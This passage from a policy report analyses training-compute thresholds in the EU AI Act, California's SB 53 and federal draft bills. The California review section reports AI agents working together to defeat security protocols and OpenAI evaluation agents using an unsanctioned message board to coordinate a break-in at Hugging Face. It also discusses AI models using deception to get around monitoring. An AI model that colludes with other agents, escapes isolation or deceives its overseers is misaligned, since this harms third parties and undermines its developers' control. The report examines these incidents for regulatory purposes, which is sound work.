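Compute is still informative, however. When a company's methods stay the same, more compute reliably gives a better model, which is why developers keep buying chips. A general-purpose model trained with very little compute is also unlikely to be among the most capable. A low enough threshold can therefore still help a regulator rule models out, but how long it stays low enough depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of nine over two years. At 16-fold a year, it would fall by a factor of 256.

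## What does a count of training compute leave out?

A count of training compute leaves out better algorithms, which let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. It also misses, or counts only in part, the ability a model gains from computation during use, from learning to imitate a stronger model, from training on text that other models wrote, and from software tools.

### Computation at the time of use

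Inference compute is the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A model that reasons at length before answering uses more of it, and so does an agent, which works through a task in many steps. With more inference compute, an agent can plan, check its work and fix mistakes in one long attempt, or make several separate attempts, one of which may succeed.

In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models with different token budgets. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task improved results on software engineering tests by about 25%. The effect on hacking tasks was larger. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance of completing a task that takes about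 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did.

Inference on a single task takes very little compute compared with training. A model performs about 2 operations per active parameter for each token, so one with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need roughly 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) FLOP, or 3.7 × 10^18, to process 50 million tokens. That is about a millionth of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Adding one task's inference compute to the training total would barely change it, even when that compute determines whether the model succeeds at the task.

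Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 counts inference after release. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) agree with leaving it out of a threshold aimed at developers, because it is mostly downstream users who decide how much inference to run. They would count inference that forms part of training. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, used about 500 times as much computation to search for a good move as to train on the result.

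Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. As inference gets cheaper, users can afford more tokens, so a model can do more in practice two years after its release than on the first day, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

### Lessons from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher". The student often learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which contain more information than the one token that actually came next.

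In January 2025, DeepSeek reported a direct comparison of two ways to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It trained one copy with large-scale reinforcement learning and distilled another by training it on examples prepared with its much larger model DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the first copy scored 47% and the distilled copy scored 72.6%. Distillation is also common among large developers. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, notes that Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

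Synthetic data is text, code or other material that a model generates for training. It can supply what the internet lacks, such as millions of school mathematics problems with every step written out. In a 2023 experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, training on such data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the compute of its original training. Generating the data can take far more compute than that. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget, which it called a relatively extreme case.

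The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) exclude the compute used to train a teacher model but include the compute used to generate synthetic data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. SB 53's definition mentions neither teacher models nor synthetic data.

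Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out the compute used to generate most synthetic data. They consider generating data more like collecting it than like training, because a dataset remains useful after one model has learned from it. The Commission's rule does count this compute, so a developer that trains five models on one private synthetic dataset presumably has to add the full amount to each model's total.

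### Tools

A tool is software that a model can operate, such as a web browser, a database or a program for running code. Tools give the model information it did not learn in training and let it test its answers. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, connects a Claude model to a programmer's files and tools so that the model can work as a coding assistant.

Epoch AI reports that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025, performed significantly better with tools than without them, though its training compute was the same. Tools also affect how much a model gains from a larger inference budget. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where an agent could check its own work, such as by running code. But on a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

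Training a model to use tools adds to its compute total under both laws, but connecting a finished model to a new tool does not. The EU can still consider tools, which are among its criteria for designating a model below 10^25 FLOP.

### The EU and California totals compared

Under SB 53's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, the total includes compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, apart from listed exceptions. The table shows how the two apply to the main thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

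| Use of compute | In the EU total? | In California's total? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher model | No | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | No | Not mentioned |
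| Research that leads to better training methods | No | Not mentioned |
| Inference after release | No | No |
| Tools added after training | No | No |

A reward model scores another model's attempts during reinforcement learning, and its quality limits what the other model can learn. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's researchers credited their reward model and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

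The research exception matters most for a company like Anthropic, which spends heavily on experiments. The guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as an exploratory project that yields a more efficient training technique. That wording may not suit future research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic expects AI to do more of the work of improving algorithms. If an AI agent runs an experiment and uses the result to rewrite the training code, perhaps no human has learnt the lesson, and the guidelines leave unclear whether the experiment then counts.

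### A model modified three times

The two sets of rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model. Another company becomes the provider of a new model, with its own duties, only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the original training compute.

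The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes ten times as much compute for a model with ten times the parameters, so a fixed amount would have applied unequally to the two models.

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and company B then modifies it three times.

| Step | Compute (FLOP) | California's running total (FLOP) | B's compute as a share of A's |
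|---|---|---|---|
| A's original training | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 0% |
| B's fine-tuning | 1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 12.5% |
| B's reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24 | 9.8 × 10^25 | 22.5% |
| B's later update | 7 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^26 | 31% |

Under a literal reading of California's definition, the model becomes a frontier model after the last update, when its total compute passes 10^26 operations. That does not settle whether B has duties there, because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use. In the EU, the original model was already in the upper tier, and B's work does not change that. B's modifications together use less than a third of A's compute, so B does not become a provider.

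Two details could change the EU result. If B made another update with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its combined share would rise to 37.5%, but the guidelines do not specify whether to add successive modifications together. If A kept its training total secret and B could not estimate it, B would have to use a substitute limit of a third of 10^25 FLOP. B's first round of fine-tuning used three times that amount, so B would be a provider from that round on.

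A modification can change a model's capabilities while using much less than a third of the original training compute. DeepSeek turned DeepSeek-V3 into the reasoning model R1 with roughly a fifth of the compute used for pretraining. The one-third rule did not apply because DeepSeek was modifying its own model, but another company making a change of that size would have fallen well short of the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

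### Not all operations are equal

Both laws count every operation equally, although chips can do some much faster than others. Computers store numbers in formats of different lengths, such as 32, 16 or 8 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but each halving of the length typically doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second.

A count of training compute leaves out the numerical precision of the operations. A training run of 10^26 FLOP on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at half their peak speed takes about 94 days at 16 bits and about 47 days at 8 bits, but the FLOP count is the same. The guidelines tell developers to count all operations equally, whatever the precision. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing between formats.

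Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, makes sense for a measure of capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations at 16 bits. But operations in shorter formats cost less, so the total becomes a poorer guide to cost, and therefore to whether a company is large enough to bear the duties. The move to these formats is another reason a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach.

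Some experimental models replace most multiplications with additions of very low-precision numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that for one such design, BitNet, the 6 in the formula C ≈ 6ND could fall to about 0.16. They get this figure by dividing 6 by a 38-fold saving in energy. But the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of how much energy they use, so the total should fall much less.

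Some kinds of training also improve capability more than others for the same amount of compute. OpenAI's o1 was probably built on GPT-4o, with added reasoning training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Epoch AI reports that the score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, and estimates that spending the same compute on more pretraining would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from o1 reasoning for longer when answering. Still, a law that adds up the compute from both kinds of training gives reasoning training far less weight than its effect on capability justifies.

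In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because later stages usually took only about 1% as much compute. That argument weakened only months later with R1, where the later stages' share was about a fifth. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. Both laws count compute for reasoning training, which now looks like the better choice.

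### Checking a total from outside

Outsiders can check DeepSeek-V3's training compute in two ways, because DeepSeek published both the model's parameter and token counts and the chip-hours used to train it. Most leading developers publish neither set of figures. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said disclosing such information hurts a developer competitively, but that the issue had become too important to keep Anthropic's figures secret.

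Even with full figures, a count of training compute is inexact. Across 23 models for which both estimation methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU threshold.

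Regulators can find out more than the public can. The Commission can demand documents, and could compare a developer's two estimates with each other and with the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues point out that this would reveal inconsistencies but not carefully falsified records. Cloud companies' billing data would be more independent, but it gives only an upper limit on training compute, because customers also use the chips for other work. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's help to get the data.

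A meter built into the chip would be more direct. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. The paper cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years for enough data centres to install it. If work started in 2026, it would finish in late 2031 at the earliest.

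For now, outsiders mostly depend on developers' cooperation. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. The company also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. That access would allow a much better check than any outsider can make today, but it would cover only one company, which would set the terms.

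### Why count anyway?

Training compute is the only major input to capability that a developer can express as a single comparable number before the model exists. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers have a reliable figure between a few days and two weeks before pretraining starts. The guidelines require an estimate before pretraining starts and further monitoring for as long as the model is in use. Before training, nobody can know which tools people will connect to the model or how many tokens they will use on a task.

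A count of training compute does not have to predict capability precisely if it is only a first filter. Erben and colleagues would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and would rely on the EU's power to designate individual models to cover capable ones below the threshold.

Broader accounting rules can capture some of the omitted compute. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters, or that produces training material specific to that model's current state. This would cover self-play and other new forms of reinforcement learning without a rule change for each technique. To limit paperwork, developers could leave minor items out of the detailed records if together they came to less than 20% of the total.

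Distillation is harder to account for. Suppose a teacher model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 10^24. Counting only the student's compute ignores the source of much of its ability. But adding all of the teacher's compute would put the student above the US threshold, even if it were a weak model for summarising emails on a phone. An accurate rule would count only the share of the teacher's compute that the student benefited from, and Erben and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure that.

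Merging models causes a similar problem. If a developer combines the parameters of two separately trained models that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total under the guidelines is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This exceeds the EU threshold, although merging usually improves capability much less than doubling the training compute would.

No rule for counting training compute can account for inference and tools, because people choose them after training and can change them every day. Measuring what they add requires testing the finished model with the tools and budgets its users are likely to have.

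## What happened when California reviewed its threshold?

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the legislature should change the law's compute threshold, in case it stops matching the frontier. In early December 2026 there was no sign that the department had published its first report. But a separate review, which Governor Newsom ordered after a series of incidents involving AI agents, produced recommendations on 18 November. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says that a recent California review found a serious gap, and that relying on 10^26 FLOP alone kept incidents like that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the law.

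### What the department has to consider

The California Department of Technology must review three definitions, and the law gives an aim for each. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, and "frontier developer" to developers at that frontier. "Large frontier developer", which now means one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, should apply to those with ample resources. The first two aims are relative to the frontier, so a fixed number can stop meeting them even if nobody changes it, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that this has already happened.

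The department must also weigh how early developers can tell whether the law will cover them, how easily they can work it out, and whether outsiders can check the answer. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would change little on any of these points, because developers would do the same calculation and compare the result with a different number. A capability test would give developers less advance notice. These criteria are therefore a reason to keep compute as the measure, but they don't help the department choose the number. Compute is hard for outsiders to check too, as the conflicting counts of models above 10^26 FLOP show.

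Consistency with other laws may favour keeping the old number. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. No such definition exists yet, but the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan bill before Congress, uses 10^26. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, also largely follows the state laws' definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress enacts such a definition, California might have to keep a number that federal drafters took from the states. The EU's 10^25 is a reason to go lower, though it comes from one jurisdiction's law and is not an international standard.

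The department invited comments from academics, companies, open-source developers and the public until 1 June 2026. This was before the Hugging Face break-in in July and Anthropic's disclosure in December, so commenters could not discuss either. The department can still consider both, since the law requires it to assess recent developments. The State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the public tracker entry for the department's report, lists due dates up to 2039 and showed nothing filed as of August 2026.

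### Why only the legislature can change it

An earlier version of the bill would have allowed quicker changes. It would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of "large developer" by regulation, so that the law would keep up with technology (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, July 2025).

By September, lawmakers had removed that power. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists this among several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Lawmakers replaced the power with a yearly report from the department, which can only make recommendations. They also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill. These amendments therefore made the threshold more important and harder to change.

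There are good reasons to leave the decision to legislators. A change in scope decides who has to obey the law, and companies had some reason to worry that an elected prosecutor could extend it to them. A public vote also gives them more warning than a regulation might.

The disadvantage is delay. If the department recommends a lower threshold in January 2027 and the legislature agrees that year, the change would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 on that schedule would roughly offset the progress made since the law passed. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, the new threshold would be out of date before it took effect.

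*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, says the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. The law's purpose, as the report describes it, helps explain why. Policymakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies disclose how they manage risks, government bodies check the disclosures, and legislators use the results to write better laws.

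If the threshold is too high, the law produces little of that evidence about the models just below it, which are the ones the department most needs to know about when deciding whether to lower the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary, and SB 53 would not have required the company to publish compute totals for models below the threshold.

### The governor's review

Newsom ordered the quicker review in September 2026. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to apparent attempts by individuals to create biological weapons with AI products, and to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security protocols. Newsom had signed two related laws earlier that month. One sets up a system for certifying independent organisations that assess AI models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

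California's Government Operations Agency consulted four experts and the Office of Emergency Services for the review, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The experts were Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute. The agency published the result as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*.

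The recommendations go well beyond SB 53, which lets companies write their own safety frameworks and sets no standards for what the frameworks must achieve. The report proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more incidents and maintain verified procedures for shutting their models down. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

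The governor's announcement is less clear about who would have to comply. It says the baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", but elsewhere it refers to independent oversight of "powerful AI models". It does not mention 10^26 FLOP or offer a replacement. Standards for all AI companies would need no size threshold. But independent testing at every stage would be a heavy burden for a start-up with three employees, so a bill based on the report would probably have to exempt some companies. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and the legislature and the next governor will have to decide which ones.

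The specific criticism of 10^26 comes from McCandlish, who described it in public comments accompanying Anthropic's disclosure on 4 December. McCandlish was most likely referring to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. That report came out 16 days earlier, after incidents of the kind McCandlish mentioned, whereas the Department of Technology's report does not seem to have been available. McCandlish's account is a brief paraphrase by an executive whose company wants a lower threshold, so it is weaker evidence than the report's own wording would be. The text of SB 53 is a better test of whether the criticism is right.

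### Would a lower threshold have covered the break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents involving their frontier models, but only encourages them to report incidents involving other foundation models. OpenAI counts as a frontier developer if, as CSIS reports, GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, but that does not extend the reporting duty to its smaller models. If the agents in the break-in ran on a model below the threshold, OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report what they did. McCandlish's account implies that the model was below the threshold, though it does not give a compute figure.

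A lower compute threshold might not have been enough, because the law also defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. There are four kinds:

- access to a model's parameters, or changes to them, without authorisation, if this causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
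- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody is known to have died or been hurt in the break-in, and nothing suggests damage on the scale of $1 billion, so the remaining criterion is deception. The agents' use of the message board might qualify, since OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception, but this was a test of hacking. OpenAI could reply that using an unapproved channel does not amount to deceiving the developer, or that the episode did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

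The September 2025 amendments also contributed to the narrow definition by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. A state that wants to receive reports of break-ins like this one would therefore have to change the definitions of both an incident and a frontier model. The November recommendation to expand incident reporting would help with the definition of an incident.

### Anthropic's proposal for 10^25

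Anthropic had proposed a lower threshold in June 2026, the month before the break-in. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) recommended covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for dangers in four areas: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report every six months and hire an independent evaluator.

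According to the framework, these limits are based on the company's current understanding of how much training a potentially dangerous model requires, but that amount may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make more sense. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* estimated that the proposal would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Anthropic has also pressed states to adopt tougher rules. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, told WIRED that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED disagreed, pointing out that developing a competitive frontier model now costs billions of dollars, so a handful of promising start-ups could meet it.

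Anthropic also says that the lower threshold would affect it more than most other developers. A threshold of 10^25 would extend California's reporting duties to many Anthropic models that now fall outside them. The comparison with other developers is harder to check. On Epoch AI's 2025 list, other companies had most of the models between the two thresholds. But that list is more than a year old, and Anthropic's rivals have not said how many of their 2026 models fall in that range.

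The reporting duties would probably cost Anthropic little. SB 53 lets a developer meet the transparency duty by including the required information in a system card, which describes a model's abilities and tests, and Anthropic already publishes system cards. The outside evaluations and regular risk reports in Anthropic's own proposal would cost more.

McCandlish disclosed that some capable models took far less than 10^26 FLOP. If any of them took less than 10^25 FLOP, the company's proposed threshold would not cover them either.

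### Sacks's objection

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, criticized its scope on X. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, where Sacks asks whether 10^25 FLOP is still the frontier. He thought some of the ideas could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", but wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

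The draft does not name Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*). But Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed its origin in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino called the draft a translation of the June framework into legislative language.

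The leaked draft, however, differs somewhat from the June framework in whom it covers. The June framework would impose no duties on a company that did not meet its revenue or spending test. According to Rijo, the leaked draft has two tiers and defines a frontier developer as anyone in interstate or foreign commerce who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^25 operations. That definition has no minimum company size. The draft also has a $500 million revenue test, which apparently defines the upper tier, as in California. According to Rijo's summary, the biggest labs would have to publish safety plans, report dangerous incidents and pay for outside checks.

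| Text | Compute threshold | Company size needed for any duty | Company size needed for the heaviest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | 10^26 | None | More than $500 million in total revenue |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI research spending | Same |
| Leaked draft (September 2026) | 10^25 | None | $500 million revenue test, apparently |

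Sacks's objection is therefore much stronger against the leaked draft than against the June framework. In the draft, any developer that trains a large enough model is in the lower tier, and such training keeps getting cheaper. If the price trend continues, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $430,000 by late 2030, which many start-ups could afford.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration if it means companies that train their own models, because most software companies use models that someone else trained. The top of Kumar and Manning's forecast range for the end of 2028 is about 300 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide, and many of the developers will have made more than one.

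The draft's treatment of fine-tuning could bring in far more companies, though. Like California's law, the draft adds the compute used in later modifications to that of the original training run. But California counts a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses, or intends to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Rijo mentions no such condition in describing the draft. If there is none, a regulator could argue that a start-up has "trained" a frontier model when it makes a small adjustment to a large open one. Copying the condition from SB 53 into the draft would rule out that reading.

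The revenue test could also produce odd results if it counts all revenue, as California's does. The oil company Aramco, whose Metabrain model is just above 10^25 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, would then face the heaviest duties even if it earned almost nothing from AI. The June framework avoids this by counting only revenue from AI, but its alternative test of research spending could still cover such a company.

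Measured by compute, 10^25 is not "still the frontier", since Grok 4 used far more. Whether models trained with that much compute are still at the frontier of capability is less clear, as Anthropic's disclosure showed seven weeks after Sacks's post. To cover every frontier model, a threshold must be lower than the compute used to train the most efficient one. It will then also cover some ordinary models, but a company-size test can exempt any small firms that develop them. The June framework combines a compute threshold with a size test for all its duties, whereas the leaked draft apparently does so only for the heavier ones.

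### A federal 10^25 that nobody can adjust

The leaked draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. States would keep their laws on matters such as child safety, but California's Department of Technology would be reviewing a definition that had little legal effect.

AI safety advocates criticised the draft for this and for making dangerous models too hard to block. The draft would let a court block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Those figures come from California law, and an incident like the Hugging Face break-in would probably not reach them, however little compute had gone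 into the model. Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds, and that Anthropic would rewrite the part on state laws to make clear that states keep an important role.

Hashim also calls the draft "remarkably rigid". The Commerce Department would enforce it but could not set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would override the state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. The June framework, by contrast, called for a yearly review of who is covered and suggested that an agency might update its guidance by regulation, with safeguards against abuse.

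If the compute threshold is equally rigid, Sacks's prediction becomes more plausible, because it depends on the number staying at 10^25 while training gets cheaper. Safety advocates would have the opposite problem, since better algorithms would let more dangerous models fall below the same number. California's legislature can respond to a yearly recommendation, but under the federal draft, a correction in either direction might require another act of Congress.

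## Can a threshold be made to update itself?

A legislature can include a method for updating the threshold in the law, so that it doesn't have to pass a new act each time the number goes out of date. The law can adjust the threshold every year by a formula, define it relative to other models, or let an agency amend it. Before choosing a method, drafters have to decide what the update should keep the same.

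### What should stay constant

Heim and Koessler point out that progress in algorithms can be a reason to raise or lower a compute threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of capability has to fall. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also bring more companies within reach of the threshold, so it has to rise if it is meant to cover only a few well-funded developers.

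Suppose that in late 2026 the European Commission wanted to update the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which dates from late 2023. The new threshold would depend on what the Commission held constant.

| What stays the same | Basis for the calculation | Threshold in late 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of a model at the threshold | Efficiency improves sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Capability of a model at the threshold | Efficiency improves threefold a year | 3.7 × 10^23 |
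| Cost of reaching it, about $7 million in chip rental | A dollar buys 49% more compute each year | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Distance from the largest known run, a factor of five | Grok 4, at 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Number of known models above it, four in 2023 | Three known models above 10^26 in May 2026 | About 10^26 |

Even at the slower rate of progress, a threshold that holds capability constant would be about 270 times lower than one that holds the number of models constant. The lower threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the EU's tier for the most advanced models would begin at about the level of the Commission's example of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which most definitions call small. The higher threshold would be 10^26 FLOP, which would leave out most of the models Anthropic released in 2026.

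The table has no row for holding risk constant, because risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. If defences against hacking improve faster than defences against biological weapons, a single threshold can't hold both risks constant, because the threshold for hacking could stay where it is, or even rise, while the one for biological weapons would still have to fall.

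Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, since better defences could let it fall more slowly or even rise. This limit holds only if the threat doesn't grow. If more people become willing and able to misuse AI, less capable models become a concern, and the threshold might have to fall faster than algorithms improve.

They also expect a precautionary threshold to rise as knowledge improves. Regulators cover many models because those models might be dangerous, and testing can show that some are not.

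### Letting an agency change the number

Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act, in the text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The article gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments. The Commission makes these amendments through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a new vote on the whole of it.

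These examples don't make clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation changes who can afford to cross the threshold but not what a model above it can do. They also criticise the article for leaving out new knowledge about which models are dangerous and changes in society's ability to cope with them.

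The phrase "state of the art" is the best clue to what the EU wanted to hold constant. Heim and Koessler read the Act's upper tier as a changing group of models at the frontier, which implies that the threshold should follow the frontier. But the frontier of compute and the frontier of capability have diverged since they wrote. Setting the threshold by the largest known training run would raise it to about 10^26 FLOP, while covering every model at the frontier of capability in 2026 would require a lower one.

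The Commission had not used its power to change the figure by 27 July 2026, the date of the Service Desk's text. The Commission "shall" use that power "when necessary", which lets it decide when the duty applies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi described the issue as a test of how rules that can change fit with legal predictability, since companies plan around the current number. Heim and Koessler, writing about the similar power in the 2023 US order, advised officials to review the threshold at least every couple of months.

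The Commission may not have the staff for that. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Published counts of models above 10^25 FLOP range from about 18 to 33, which leaves one or two officials per model. If the count reaches 77 by the end of 2026, Kumar and Manning's median forecast, there will be about two models per official. A threshold that is too low therefore adds to the workload of the officials who would have to revise it.

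In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to update its thresholds "as needed on a regular basis". The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order four months later, when the interim threshold of 10^26 was still in place.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, gave much more detailed instructions. According to the text archived by AGORA, the state's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the training and fine-tuning thresholds by 1 January 2027, and every year after. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. Its members were to include specialists in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The updated thresholds would have had to apply to models that posed a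 significant risk of critical harm, so the bill would have held risk constant.

The bill also listed evidence for the agency to consider, including how much compute had gone into "covered models" identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm. If only the largest covered models turned out to be dangerous, the agency would have had grounds to raise the threshold. But covered models are by definition above the threshold, so evidence about them cannot reveal a dangerous model below it. To find one, the agency would have had to rely on the scientific literature and on comments from outsiders.

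Lowering the compute threshold might have achieved nothing anyway. The agency could change the compute thresholds but not the separate condition that training cost more than $100 million. If chip prices follow their trend, $100 million will buy about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP in late 2026, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP will cost about $10 million. If the agency had found models of that size dangerous and lowered the threshold to cover them, the cost condition would still have exempted them.

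If the agency issued no regulation, the original figures stayed in force. This avoided a gap in the law, but anyone who preferred the old figures could keep them by delaying the regulation. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires only a yearly recommendation to the legislature.

Some of these delays are avoidable. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that Congress could authorise agencies to issue interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented on them. It also cites a survey for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. All the agencies in the survey said periodic reviews had led to real improvements at least sometimes, and agencies were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a set interval for them.

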